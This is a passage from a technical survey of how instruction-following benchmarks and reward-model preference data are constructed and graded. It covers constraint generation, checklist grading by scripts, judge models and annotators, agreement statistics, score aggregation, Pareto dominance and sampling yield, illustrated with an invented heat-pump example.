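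IF-RewardBench and Tsinghua IFBench also categorize constraints differently. C2 would be a keyword constraint in Tsinghua IFBench but a content constraint in IF-RewardBench, which has no keyword category. A reward model's results on "content" constraints therefore aren't directly comparable across the two benchmarks.

### Starting from a response

Constraint back-translation means starting with a finished response and writing constraints that it already meets. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the technique from a 2024 paper by several of the same researchers. It collects correct responses to maths, question-answering and coding tasks, then derives five constraints from each, covering method, length, style, keywords and structure.

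For length and keywords, scripts measured the response and inserted the result into a template. For the other three, the language model Qwen3-32B generated a description of the response. For the plain 115-word answer about the heat pump, a script might use the word count to write a length limit, while Qwen3-32B might describe the tone as suitable for a child.

If the descriptions are accurate, the original response meets all the constraints, so they can be met together and this method needs no contradiction filter. The researchers checked 200 constraints by hand and found that 195 (97.5%) matched the response. If errors are independent, about 12% of instructions with five constraints would contain at least one that the original response doesn't meet.

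These constraints describe what a model already does, which is a drawback for preference data. If a policy model usually explains heat pumps in about 115 words, few of its responses will break a limit of 120 and be usable as rejected examples. A researcher could get more violations by taking the constraints from one model's response and sampling answers from another. Qi and colleagues also appended the constraints in random order, so in this experiment they stood apart from the task. Anyone who worked them into the request afterwards would face the same paraphrase errors as before.

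Their main result also matters for preference data. Adding the constraints made every model fail some tasks, even though it had already solved all of them and produced responses that fitted the constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 21 models tested and solved 91.4% of its tasks again, averaged over the three areas. The weakest, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 64.1%.

A response can therefore meet every constraint and still be wrong. Suppose an answer about the heat pump has 110 words, mentions a refrigerator, avoids bullets and suits a child, but claims that the pump burns gas. It would pass all four checks, so if the checklist contains only C1 to C4, the false answer could become the chosen response.

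### Leaving out the steps

An instruction can set an exact constraint without stating its value. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates such constraints from reasoning graphs. Each node is one step, and each arrow shows that one step needs the result of another. A knowledge node supplies a fact, a mathematical node does a calculation, and a conditional node tests something or chooses between branches.

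C1 could come from a graph with three nodes:

1. Knowledge: an hour has 60 minutes.
2. Mathematical: two hours have 2 × 60 = 120 minutes.
3. Conditional: does the response have at most 120 words?

The instruction then leaves out the intermediate results: "Explain how a heat pump warms a house in winter, using no more words than there are minutes in two hours." The policy model has to work out the limit, but a program can still check that the response has no more than 120 words. This is the main advantage over "short enough to read aloud in a minute", which also hides the number but doesn't set an exact limit that a program could check.

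Yang and colleagues sample the nodes from prepared banks of facts, operations and checkable conditions. A language model connects them and writes the constraint in ordinary language. The researchers pair each constraint with verification code and test it repeatedly, then combine several constraints with a user's query. Another model filters out illogical instructions. The resulting dataset has 22,280 examples, including multi-turn conversations. On the test portion, the best existing model met every requirement in 62.2% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 21.4%.

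These instructions are more like puzzles than the requests people usually write. Few users would express a word limit as the number of minutes in two hours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on facts collected in advance limits the variety of their data.

The best reply to this objection is that training on the puzzles also improved performance on other tasks. After supervised fine-tuning and RL, Qwen3-32B met every requirement in 57.6% of the test cases, and its scores on five outside benchmarks rose by an average of 9.9 points. The training included worked reasoning and several kinds of reward, so these gains can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

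The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 7,777 examples, once with reasoning that followed the graph and once with the model's original style of thinking. The graph-based reasoning made almost no difference to how often the model met every requirement (41.9% of test cases, compared with 41.8%), but it raised the score on MultiChallenge, an outside benchmark of long conversations, from 46.4% to 54.1%. Both versions were trained on instructions with hidden steps, so this comparison doesn't show whether hiding the steps matters. Testing that would also require training a model on the same constraints with the steps written out.

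### Effects of rewording

If a change of wording alone can alter a model's behaviour, then scores on woven constraints may partly reflect how GPT-4o phrased them. As a control in their study of interference, Qi and colleagues reworded maths problems without changing their meaning or adding constraints, making each as long as the version with five constraints. Six models solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of the reworded problems, all of which they had solved in their original wording. Some of the loss would probably have occurred if the models had tried the original problems again. With the constraints appended, the models solved fewer problems, between 86.5% and 91.3%.

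They also tried three other ways of structuring the instruction with its constraints. Qwen3-32B's success rate stayed between 91.2% and 91.4% across all four structures, while GLM-Z1-32B's fell from 89.9% on the standard structure to 77.9% on one of the others. An instruction's structure can therefore affect models of the same size very differently.

These percentages measure correct solutions to maths problems, so they don't show whether the models met the constraints. They also cover only policy models, though there is some reason to expect reward models to be sensitive as well. Malik and colleagues cite reWordBench, a test by Wu and colleagues that covers changes such as typos, as evidence that reward models can be surprisingly brittle. But a reward model that is sensitive to typos won't necessarily miss a constraint in a subordinate clause.

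A direct test would use a reward model to compare the same pairs of responses under two versions of each instruction, one that lists the constraints and one that weaves them into the prose. If the model picked the compliant response less often with the prose version, the wording would be responsible. Researchers would first have to confirm that both versions state the same constraints. Otherwise, they might attribute an error to the reward model when the paraphrase had dropped a constraint.

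## Grading a response against each constraint

Checking a response requires a written list of constraints, so in most projects a language model or a person first splits the instruction into a checklist. A program, a judge model or a person then scores each item, usually 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and a formula combines the scores into one grade. An error at any of these steps can make the worse response the chosen one in a preference pair.

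### Splitting the instruction

For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues prompted a language model to read the system prompt, the conversation history and the last message, and list every constraint in order. Each item should state one requirement and make sense without the others. They told the model not to repeat constraints and to merge any that depend on each other. The basic task also counts as a constraint, so the heat-pump checklist would contain C1 to C4 and a fifth item requiring the response to explain how a heat pump warms a house in winter. An answer claiming that the pump burns gas would probably fail that item.

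The annotators who corrected these checklists removed items that were vague or no longer applied. Vague items, such as "your response must be correct", give a grader nothing specific to check. A ban on bulleted lists no longer applies if the user later asks for bullets.

These rules suit woven constraints better than inferred ones. The prompt tells the model to leave out background information, and the model could easily mistake a remark like "It's for my daughter's primary-school class" for background. C4 would then be missing from the checklist, and no grader would look for it. An annotator might add it, but the guidelines also tell annotators not to invent constraints.

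A constraint can be on the checklist and still be hard to grade. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives five tests for a grading criterion: it should measure one behaviour, contain no contradictions, concern something visible in the prompt or response, describe high and low scores concretely, and state clearly when it applies. The tests are meant for criteria that developers reuse across many prompts, but they also work for single checklist items. "Suits a ten-year-old" fails the fourth test because it doesn't describe an unsuitable answer. "Explains every technical term" is more concrete, but an answer could do that and still confuse a child.

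### One response, three kinds of grader

Suppose a policy model writes this answer:

A heat pump works like a refrigerator in reverse. Even cold winter air holds some heat, and the pump moves it indoors. Outside, a cold liquid absorbs heat and turns into a gas. A compressor squeezes the gas, which makes it much hotter. Indoors, the gas releases its heat into the room through a condenser and turns back into a liquid, which returns outside to collect more heat.

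The table shows verdicts that a short script, a judge model and two annotators might plausibly return. They are invented, like the answer.

| Constraint | Script | Judge model | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: at most 120 words | pass (counts 75) | pass (estimates 90) | pass, pass |
| C2: contains "refrigerator" | pass | pass | pass, pass |
| C3: no bulleted lists | pass (finds no "-", "*" or "•") | fail (the arrows mark a list) | fail, fail |
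| C4: suits a ten-year-old | no verdict | pass | pass, fail |

The answer has 72 words, but the script counts 75 because it splits the text at spaces and treats each arrow as a word. Neither this error nor the judge model's poor estimate changes the verdict, because the answer is far below the limit, but either error would change it if the answer had 118 words.

The script gets C3 wrong because its list of bullet markers doesn't include arrows. Its developer could add them, but the next answer might use emoji as bullets. On C4, one annotator objects that the answer never explains "condenser", while the other thinks a child could follow the sentence anyway. If an inspector sides with the second annotator, the final verdicts for C1 to C4 are 1, 1, 0, 1.

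### Where programs fail

Wen and colleagues describe two kinds of constraint that a program can't check reliably, though they can look easy to check because they contain a number or a formatting rule. The first kind applies to only part of the response, as in their request for ten titles of at most eight words each. Suppose one line reads "1. Warm Air from Cold Air: How Heat Pumps Work". The title has nine words with its subtitle and five without it, and a carelessly written script would also count the "1." as a word.

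The second kind of constraint depends on both form and meaning. Their example is an instruction to put every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold. A program can find the bold words, but it can't easily tell that "cold" expresses a feeling in "a cold reply" but not in "cold air". It also has to find the adjectives that should be bold and aren't, which means interpreting the whole response.

A developer can have a language model extract the titles or adjectives from a response, then use a program to count them or check the formatting. The program counts the extracted items exactly, but extraction errors can still make the verdict wrong.

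In IF-RewardBench, scripts graded the responses to only 218 of the 842 instructions (26%). Those instructions came from three older benchmarks, including Ai2 IFBench, that supplied a script for each constraint. People graded the responses to the rest, including their compliance with any word limits.

### Verdicts from people

Wen and colleagues recruited 22 annotators, all students or graduates, who first had to pass an exam. For each response, two of them independently marked every checklist item as followed or not followed and gave a short reason. An inspector then reviewed every response on which the two disagreed and about a third of the others. When the inspector found a discrepancy, the group discussed it until they reached a consensus.

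The two annotators agreed on 92% of verdicts at first. This sounds high, but most responses follow most constraints, so two people who answered "followed" nearly every time would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if both annotators kept their usual proportions of "followed" and "not followed" but assigned them at random. Suppose each marks 86% of items as followed. By chance, both would say "followed" on 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% of items and "not followed" on 0.14 × 0.14 = 2%, so p_e is 0.76. With p_o at 0.92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.67, the value Wen and colleagues report, which means the annotators achieved about two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

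In a later cross-validation stage, agreement rose to 95% and kappa to 0.87. The first kappa compares two people who worked independently, while the second compares annotators with the final labels. These annotators could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, which makes agreement easier.

The mix of verdicts probably also changed. In the finished benchmark, 74.6% of the verdicts are "followed", so chance agreement is about 0.62. With that mix, the original 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.79. More than half of the rise in kappa from 0.67 to 0.87 could therefore come from the mix rather than from more careful annotation. The relevant figure for how often two people independently reach the same verdict is 0.67.

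The dataset cost about $15,000, or roughly $2.50 for each of its 6,011 responses. That is affordable for a benchmark, but a training set with hundreds of thousands of responses would cost far more at the same rate, which is why developers turn to judge models.

### Verdicts from judge models

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how often judge models get a single verdict right. Its benchmark has 3,486 items, each with an instruction, a response and one checklist item. To find difficult cases, Pan and colleagues had four judge models grade whole checklists, and discarded the items on which all four agreed. The same models then graded the remaining items one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the Easy set. For the others, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. If these two verdicts matched, Pan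 and colleagues put the item in the Hard set with that verdict as its label, and otherwise they dropped it.

Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on constraints that the response met and its accuracy on those the response broke, so guessing scores about 50%. By this measure, GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, scored 84.4% on Easy and 56.0% on Hard. On Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

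The Hard scores don't rank these models fairly. They favor o3 because it helped set the labels. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage because it was one of the four original judges, and an item entered the Hard set only if those judges disagreed. The labels also contain errors. When two people checked 160 items from the benchmark, they agreed with the label on 85%, with a kappa of 0.70. The Hard scores are also a weak guide to performance on ordinary checklists, because Pan and colleagues removed the easiest items at the start.

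Their comparison of grading methods is more useful in practice. A judge model can grade each checklist item in a separate call or grade the whole checklist in one call, as Wen and colleagues' judge did to save money. On a sample from both sets, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with a single call, writing out its reasoning both times. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%, respectively. Reasoning before the verdict also raised scores by 7 to 9 points.

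The selection of items exaggerates GPT-4.1's gain from separate calls. GPT-4.1 was also one of the original judges, and an Easy item's label is by construction the verdict GPT-4.1 gave when grading that item alone. Qwen2.5-32B wasn't an original judge, so its gain of 7.5 points is better evidence, although it was also measured on items that had caused disagreement when judges graded whole checklists.

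The choice of judge can also change a benchmark's results. Pan and colleagues had three judge models grade the same responses from a small Qwen model. When the judges graded a whole checklist in one call without written reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave the responses 55% and GPT-4o gave them 80%. When the judges graded each item in a separate call and wrote out their reasoning, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 25 points to 12.

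#### Repeating the same verdict

A judge model can reach the same verdict every time but for different reasons. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judge models grade 320 texts, such as performance reviews, against checklists. Each judge graded each text 90 times at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. On average, more than 99% of the repeated verdicts on an item agreed.

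The explanations varied much more. For a 200-word limit, a judge's most common word count appeared in only 19% of its runs on average. For a 500-word limit, it appeared in 30%. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and return "pass" both times. When the task was to find separate items in the text, such as at least two project examples, the explanations matched in more than 90% of runs.

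The study measures repeatability, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong. If a text is far from the word limit, the judge's count can vary without affecting the verdict. But a judge whose count varies can't reliably distinguish 118 words from 122, as C1 requires. Shergadwala recommends using code for anything that code can verify and reserving judge models for meaning and style.

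The same study shows that kappa can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are identical. On one item, repeated verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.52. The agreement expected by chance was so close to 100% that a few differing verdicts lowered kappa sharply. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of items that passed.

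#### Writing the threshold into the prompt

Judge models also disagree because checklist items don't specify exactly what counts as compliance. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow scientific constraints, such as stating units or assumptions, on 334 university-level problems. As judges, GPT-5.1 initially gave a compliance score of 68.7% and Gemini 3 Flash gave 88.0%. After the researchers added the scoring points and thresholds to the judge prompt, the scores moved to 79.1% and 81.4%, reducing the gap from 19.3 points to 2.3.

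One of the judges' disputes was about whether an answer had defined its symbols. The answer introduced a general symbol for a substrate, then used S₁ and S₂ without defining them separately. One judge accepted this and the other didn't. Under the revised rule, a general definition covers numbered versions only if the answer states the connection.

A similar rule would settle the dispute over "condenser". If C4 required the answer to explain every technical term at first use, both annotators would fail the answer. They would then agree, but the standard would be stricter than the one the inspector applied, and perhaps stricter than the user wanted.

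Su and colleagues don't report a human check of the compliance verdicts, so the smaller gap shows that the judges became similarly strict, not that they became more accurate. It also doesn't show that they agreed on individual items. Two judges with pass rates of 79.1% and 81.4% could disagree on almost 40% of items if each failed only items that the other passed.

Roy and colleagues provide evidence that criteria can become more valid without judges agreeing more. They had one model write responses designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, and a second model confirm which ones did so. The share of successful attempts fell from 46.4% to 36.0% after the researchers revised the criteria, but agreement between judges barely changed (0.53 before and 0.52 after, on a scale where 1 is perfect). Researchers who measured only agreement would have missed both the original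 weakness and the improvement.

### What "automated verification" means for Tsinghua IFBench

Peng and colleagues selected the chosen and rejected responses in Tsinghua IFBench by "automated verification", but their paper gives no further detail. A program could have checked the hard constraints, but the soft ones need a judge model. Wen and colleagues list GPT-4o as the benchmark's annotator, which suggests that it judged at least the soft constraints. GPT-4o had also written the instructions and the responses.

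If so, the label on a soft constraint records GPT-4o's judgment, and a reward model that disagrees with it loses a point even if a person would agree with the reward model. GPT-4o made errors even on RubricEval's Easy items, which gives some idea of the risk of wrong labels. GPT-4o's error rate on Tsinghua IFBench could be lower, because RubricEval excludes the items that judges found easiest.

In most pairs, the rejected response breaks only one constraint. If the verdict on that constraint is wrong and the others are right, both responses comply and the pair has no correct answer. People could check a sample of the soft-constraint verdicts with fairly little effort, but Peng and colleagues don't report doing so.

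### Combining the verdicts

The same verdicts can produce very different grades, depending on the formula. The table applies four formulas to the answer with arrows, which breaks only C3, and to another answer that breaks only C4. In the formulas, j_k is the verdict on constraint k, n is the number of constraints, and w_k is a weight.

| Method | Formula | Breaks only C3 | Breaks only C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
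| Mean | r = (1/n) × Σ j_k | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All-or-nothing | r = 1 if every j_k is 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted mean (C4 counts double) | r = Σ w_k j_k / Σ w_k | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Grouped mean (C1 to C3 in one group, C4 in another) | average the verdicts in each group, then average the groups | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Wen and colleagues use the mean, which gives partial credit but depends on how finely someone split the instruction. If the checklist listed "no bulleted lists" and "written in continuous prose" as separate items, the answer with arrows would fail both and its mean would drop to 0.60. The rules against duplicate and dependent items help prevent this double counting.

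The all-or-nothing rule, which TRUEBench also uses, suits a user who needs every condition met. But it gives the same grade to an answer that breaks one constraint and one that breaks all of them, and it becomes harsher as constraints are added. On SciIF, GPT-5.2 met every constraint on 55.2% of problems with two constraints and 5.9% of those with five. If the constraints were equally hard and failures independent, the second figure would be about 23%, so the number of constraints alone doesn't explain the drop. Su and colleagues attribute it to difficulty in coordinating several requirements, but they note that few problems have that many constraints.

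Grading errors build up in the same way. If two annotators agree on 92% of single verdicts and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every item of a five-item checklist for only 66% of responses. The mean of the five verdicts is less sensitive to errors, because one wrong verdict changes it by 0.2.

Weights let a developer treat C4 as more important than C3, but users rarely say how much each condition matters, so the developer has to guess. Su and colleagues weight constraints within groups and then weight the groups. For training, they add whether the answer is correct:

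reward = 0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × correctness

Under this formula, a wrong answer that meets every constraint gets 0.70, while a correct answer with a compliance score of 0.5 gets 0.65. That ordering may suit a dataset about scientific reporting, but for the heat-pump request it could favour the answer that claims the pump burns gas.

### How badly a response breaks a constraint

None of these formulas can recover information that the verdicts have discarded. If the limit is 120 words, a 121-word answer and a 300-word answer both get 0 on C1. Both have a mean of 0.75 if they meet the other three constraints, although the first is one word over the limit and the second is two and a half times the limit.

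Binary verdicts can reverse a preference because they ignore how badly a response breaks a constraint. Suppose answer A has 300 words and no bulleted list, while answer B has 121 words and a list. Both break the length limit (C1), and B also breaks the ban on lists (C3), so binary verdicts favor A. Many users would choose B because it is much closer to the limit. Wen and colleagues had annotators remove pairs in which both responses broke a constraint but the rejected one broke it less severely.

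A graded score would keep the difference. For C1, it could fall in proportion to the overrun:

s = max(0, 1 − (words − 120) / 120) for answers over 120 words, and 1 otherwise

The 121-word answer then gets 0.99 and the 300-word answer gets 0. This puts the 121-word answer almost level with a compliant one, which is wrong if the user has to paste the text into a form that rejects anything over the limit. Halving the score of every answer over the limit would fix this by giving the 121-word answer about 0.5, well below a compliant answer and well above the 300-word one.

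The judge prompt in IF-RewardBench allows a length within 10% of a target, so "about 120 words" allows 108 to 132. This tolerance doesn't apply to a maximum such as C1. The written guidelines for annotators don't include it, and require them to fail any response that doesn't fully satisfy the constraint. A judge model could therefore pass a 110-word answer that a strict annotator had failed, and lose credit even though it followed its prompt.

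Severity is harder to measure for soft constraints because there is no count to start from. Roy and colleagues have judge models score each criterion from 0 to 10, which could distinguish one unexplained "condenser" from a page of engineering terms. But the checklist would have to describe what answers scoring 3 and 7 look like for a ten-year-old reader. Otherwise, two judges could give the same answer different scores because they use the scale differently.

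## Sampling responses and turning grades into preferences

A preference pair requires two graded responses to the same instruction, so researchers sample several responses, grade each one constraint by constraint, and keep the pairs in which the grades make one response clearly better. Some instructions never produce such a pair, and many pairs have no clear winner. Discarding these instructions and pairs limits what the finished benchmark can test.

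### Eight responses per instruction

For Tsinghua IFBench, Peng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each instruction from GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much the samples vary. Before each token, a language model gives every candidate token i a raw score z_i, and the sampler turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. If there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, these become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. A low temperature would therefore give eight similar answers about heat pumps, which would tend to meet or break the word limit together. If all eight get the same verdicts, no two of them can form a preference pair.

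The chosen response meets every constraint, and the rejected one breaks at least one. Peng and colleagues split the pairs into three subsets by the number of constraints that the rejected response breaks:

| Subset | Constraints broken | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 or more | 47 | 11% |
| Normal | 2 | 133 | 30% |
| Hard | 1 | 264 | 59% |

A pair is hardest to rank when the rejected response breaks only one constraint, because the two responses are equally compliant in every other respect. Suppose each violation lowers a reward model's score by 0.4 points, as in the earlier invented example, and the rejected response gains 1.0 for a richer explanation. With one broken constraint, the rejected response still scores 0.6 higher than the chosen one. With three, it scores 0.2 lower, so the reward model ranks the pair correctly even though it is no better at detecting violations.

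The results fit this explanation. All six trained reward models that Peng and colleagues tested were most accurate on the simple subset and least accurate on the hard one. But the count doesn't reflect how obvious each violation is. A 400-word answer that breaks only C1 belongs in the hard subset, although almost any grader would notice its length. The simple subset is also small, with only 47 pairs, so an accuracy of 80% on it has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

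### How many instructions give a pair

A rough calculation shows how many instructions to expect a pair from. Suppose a response meets each of n constraints with probability p, independently of the others. It meets all of them with probability q = pⁿ. A set of m responses gives a usable pair if at least one response complies fully and at least one doesn't:

yield = 1 − (1 − q)^m − q^m

The second term is the probability that no response complies, and the third is the probability that they all do. With five constraints and eight responses:

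| Probability of meeting one constraint (p) | Probability of meeting all five (q) | Sets of eight that give a pair | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 48% | no response complies |
| 0.746 | 0.23 | 88% | no response complies |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 99% | no response complies |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 55% | every response complies |

The 0.746 is the share of constraints that responses in IF-RewardBench follow. In the last row, the model follows constraints so well that few of its responses can be used as rejected ones. Researchers who sample from a strong policy model therefore need harder constraints, more constraints or more samples.

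The same assumptions help explain why Tsinghua IFBench has more than five hard pairs for every simple one, even though Peng and colleagues say they selected rejected responses to balance the number and categories of broken constraints. At p = 0.85, a response breaks exactly one of five constraints 39% of the time and three or more only 3% of the time. About 19% of sets of eight responses would contain one bad enough for the simple subset, so an even split would need many more samples.

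The 444 instructions left after the contradiction filter gave exactly 444 pairs, although about five should have failed to give a pair at p = 0.85, and about 232 at p = 0.60. The paper mentions neither discarded instructions nor repeated sampling. It calls the chosen response the "unique candidate" that satisfies all constraints, but this can't mean that exactly one response in each original set of eight complied, because the probability of that is 8q(1 − q)⁷, which is at most about 39%. Either "unique" means only that the researchers selected one response, or they kept sampling until they had a suitable set.

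The calculation wrongly treats constraints as independent. An answer that breaks C1 by running long also has more room for the unexplained technical terms that break C4. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, gives an idea of the size of the error. When the number of constraints rises from one to three, most models keep about a third of their original pass rate, including one that starts at 16% and one that starts at 41%. If the constraints were independent and equally hard, these two models would keep only 3% and 17%. Task selection may explain some of this difference, because *ComplexIF* removes impossible combinations by keeping only tasks where a strong model can satisfy every constraint. Conflicts between constraints lower the pass rate instead. In SciIF, the science benchmark described earlier, GPT-5.2 met all five constraints much less often than independence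 would predict.

Differences between instructions can distort the yield even more. Suppose a model fully complies with half of the instructions 88% of the time and never complies with the other half. The average q is still 0.44, but the yield falls from 99% to 32%. The instructions that never produce a pair are the hardest ones, so a benchmark built this way leaves out whatever the sampled model can't do at all.

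### Pareto dominance

The chosen response in Tsinghua IFBench always complies fully, so the benchmark never compares two flawed responses. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues compared every pair of responses to an instruction, including pairs in which both responses broke a constraint. Preferring the response with the higher mean verdict would have produced disputable preferences when each response met a constraint that the other broke.

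They used Pareto dominance instead. If j_ak is the verdict on response a for constraint k, then a is preferred to b only if:

- j_ak ≥ j_bk for every constraint k, and
- j_ak > j_bk for at least one k.

The preferred response is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. The table applies this rule to four possible answers to the heat-pump request.

| Answer | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | Mean | Preferred to |
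|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | B, C, D |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | D |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | D |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | none |

B has a higher mean than C, but the rule gives no preference between them. B is too long, while C is within the limit but uses a bulleted list and is too technical for a child. A parent would probably choose B, but someone who has to paste the text into a form with a 120-word limit could use only C.

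The rule doesn't require guessing how much each constraint matters. If one response dominates another, it has the higher weighted mean under any set of positive weights. If each response meets a constraint that the other breaks, some weights favour the first and others favour the second. Duplicate checklist items don't affect dominance either. Listing "no bulleted lists" twice would change the means in the table but none of the preferences.

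The cost is that many pairs have no winner, and the number grows with the checklist. Under the independence assumption, the probability that one of two responses dominates the other is:

2 × [(1 − p(1 − p))ⁿ − (1 − 2p(1 − p))ⁿ]

The first power is the probability that a given response does at least as well as the other on every constraint. Subtracting the second removes the cases in which the two responses get identical verdicts on every constraint, and the factor of 2 accounts for either response being the better one. At p = 0.746, one response dominates in about 51% of pairs with five constraints but only 23% with ten.

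#### Preference graphs

Wen and colleagues store the results for each instruction as a preference graph, in which each response is a point and an arrow joins two responses if one dominates the other. The graph for the four answers above has five of the six possible arrows, missing only the one between B and C.

To build these graphs, the researchers sampled eight responses to each instruction, using one of 16 language models for all eight. Two annotators then independently checked each candidate preference, and the researchers kept it only if both considered it correct and unambiguous. This left 9,145 preference relations, or 71.2% of the candidates, which implies that there were about 12,800 candidates. The researchers also dropped responses that weren't part of any relation. The finished benchmark has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, with an average of 7.14 responses and 10.86 relations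 per graph.

A graph can test whether a judge model ranks B above D when both are flawed. This matters for training, where an algorithm compares several responses to the same instruction, and perhaps none complies fully. A benchmark that only tests whether the judge picks the single compliant response can't measure this ability.

The 9,145 relations are weaker evidence than 9,145 separate pairs, because relations in the same graph share responses. For example, if the annotators passed A on C1 when it was over the limit, that one error would have created two of the five preferences. Graded correctly, A would have the same verdicts as B and would no longer dominate C.

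### The response sets of RewardBench 2 and PPE

In the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues give a reward model four responses to each of 160 prompts. One response meets the constraint appended to the prompt, and the other three break it. All four come from the same model, one of five strong models that include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers trace the word to the Greek "politikos", but only one ends every sentence with an emoji.

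The reward model gets credit only if it scores the compliant response highest of the four. Random scoring would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a single pair, which leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses much larger sets of responses for Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The instruction-following part of PPE takes its prompts from IFEval. Four models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each answered up to 500 prompts 32 times, and IFEval's checks marked every response correct or incorrect. The researchers treated a model's 32 responses to a prompt as one set and discarded sets with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct, so each remaining set had between 4 and 28 correct responses. They sampled 128 sets from each model, 512 in all, and drew five pairs from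 each set, pairing a correct response with an incorrect one.

Sampling 32 responses makes it much easier to find a compliant one. At q = 0.08, about 93% of sets of 32 would contain at least one, compared with 48% of sets of eight. But the 10% rule removes most of this gain, because only about 24% of the sets of 32 would have the four compliant responses it requires. The rule makes more sense for the multiple-choice tests elsewhere in PPE, where a model can guess the right answer, than for a word limit.

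| | Instructions | Responses | Preference relations | Models sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua IFBench | 444 | 888 | 444 | 1 |
| PPE, instruction following | 512 | 16,384 | 2,560 | 4 |
| RewardBench 2, instruction following | 160 | 640 | 480 | 5 |
| IF-RewardBench | 842 | 6,011 | 9,145 | 16 |

In all four, the rejected responses contain errors that a model made while trying to follow the actual instruction. The alternative is to create a violation deliberately, for example by editing a good response or changing the prompt to force a mistake. Frick and colleagues argue that forced errors look different from the errors a reward model encounters in training. An experiment by Malik and colleagues on another part of RewardBench 2, which tests factual accuracy, supports this. Reward models scored lowest when every rejected response contained natural errors, and higher when a system prompt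 had told the model writing the responses to introduce mistakes. Adding a bulleted list to a compliant answer about heat pumps would be a quick way to produce a rejected response, but the resulting test might be similarly easy.

### Other differences between the responses

A reward model can pick the compliant response for reasons unrelated to the constraints. If GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and a much weaker model wrote the rejected one, a reward model could pick correctly just by favoring better writing. All four benchmarks reduce this risk by taking the responses to any one instruction from a single model. Malik and colleagues consider this essential for instruction following, where a response must both answer the question and meet the constraint, and it isn't clear whether a poor answer that complies is better than a good one that doesn't.

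Their experiments give a further reason. Across responses that eight language models wrote to 977 prompts, reward models showed a slight preference for text from the language model they were built on or its close relatives. In a mixed set, a reward model built on Llama might therefore gain or lose points depending on whether Llama wrote the chosen response. The effect may be small in practice, since Malik and colleagues found that single-model and mixed sets on the factual-accuracy test didn't clearly differ in difficulty and gave highly correlated scores. But that test has no separate constraint to weigh against the quality of the answer, so mixing could still matter more for instruction following.

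Sampling from a single model makes style more consistent, but the responses still vary. The 115-word and 140-word answers in the first example could easily come from the same model, with the better explanation in the one that breaks the limit.

#### Length

Length is the difference most likely to mislead a reward model, so Wen and colleagues measured it. Chosen responses average 1,276 characters and rejected ones 1,248. The chosen response is longer in 49.35% of their relations, so a reward model that always picked the longer response would do no better than chance on the benchmark as a whole. On PPE's instruction-following pairs, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer response, was also close to chance, at 52%. It got only 31% of PPE's coding pairs right, so preference pairs aren't automatically balanced for length.

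An overall balance in length can hide opposite biases, though. Suppose half of a benchmark's instructions set a maximum length and half set a minimum. If the chosen response were always the shorter one under a maximum and the longer one under a minimum, it would be longer in 50% of pairs overall, even though length would predict the choice within each half. A reward model that scores long answers higher would do well on the minimums and badly on the maximums. Separate figures for instructions with a maximum, a minimum and no length constraint would reveal this, but Wen and colleagues report only overall figures.

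#### What the removed pairs would have tested

IF-RewardBench barely tests whether a judge model can tell a small violation from a large one. A 121-word answer and a 300-word answer that both meet C2, C3 and C4 have identical verdicts, so the dominance rule gives no preference between them. Wen and colleagues also had annotators remove pairs in which both responses broke the same constraint but the rejected one broke it less severely. This prevents bad labels but leaves the benchmark with no pairs in which severity decides the preference.

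*MCJudgeBench* (2026) keeps some of this information by labelling each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". It tests single verdicts and contains no preference pairs, but its labels would work with the dominance rule if "partial" counted as half a point. An answer with one unexplained technical term could then beat an answer full of them on C4. The labels would help less with C1, where a grader might well mark both the 121-word and the 300-word answer "no" because each clearly exceeds the limit.

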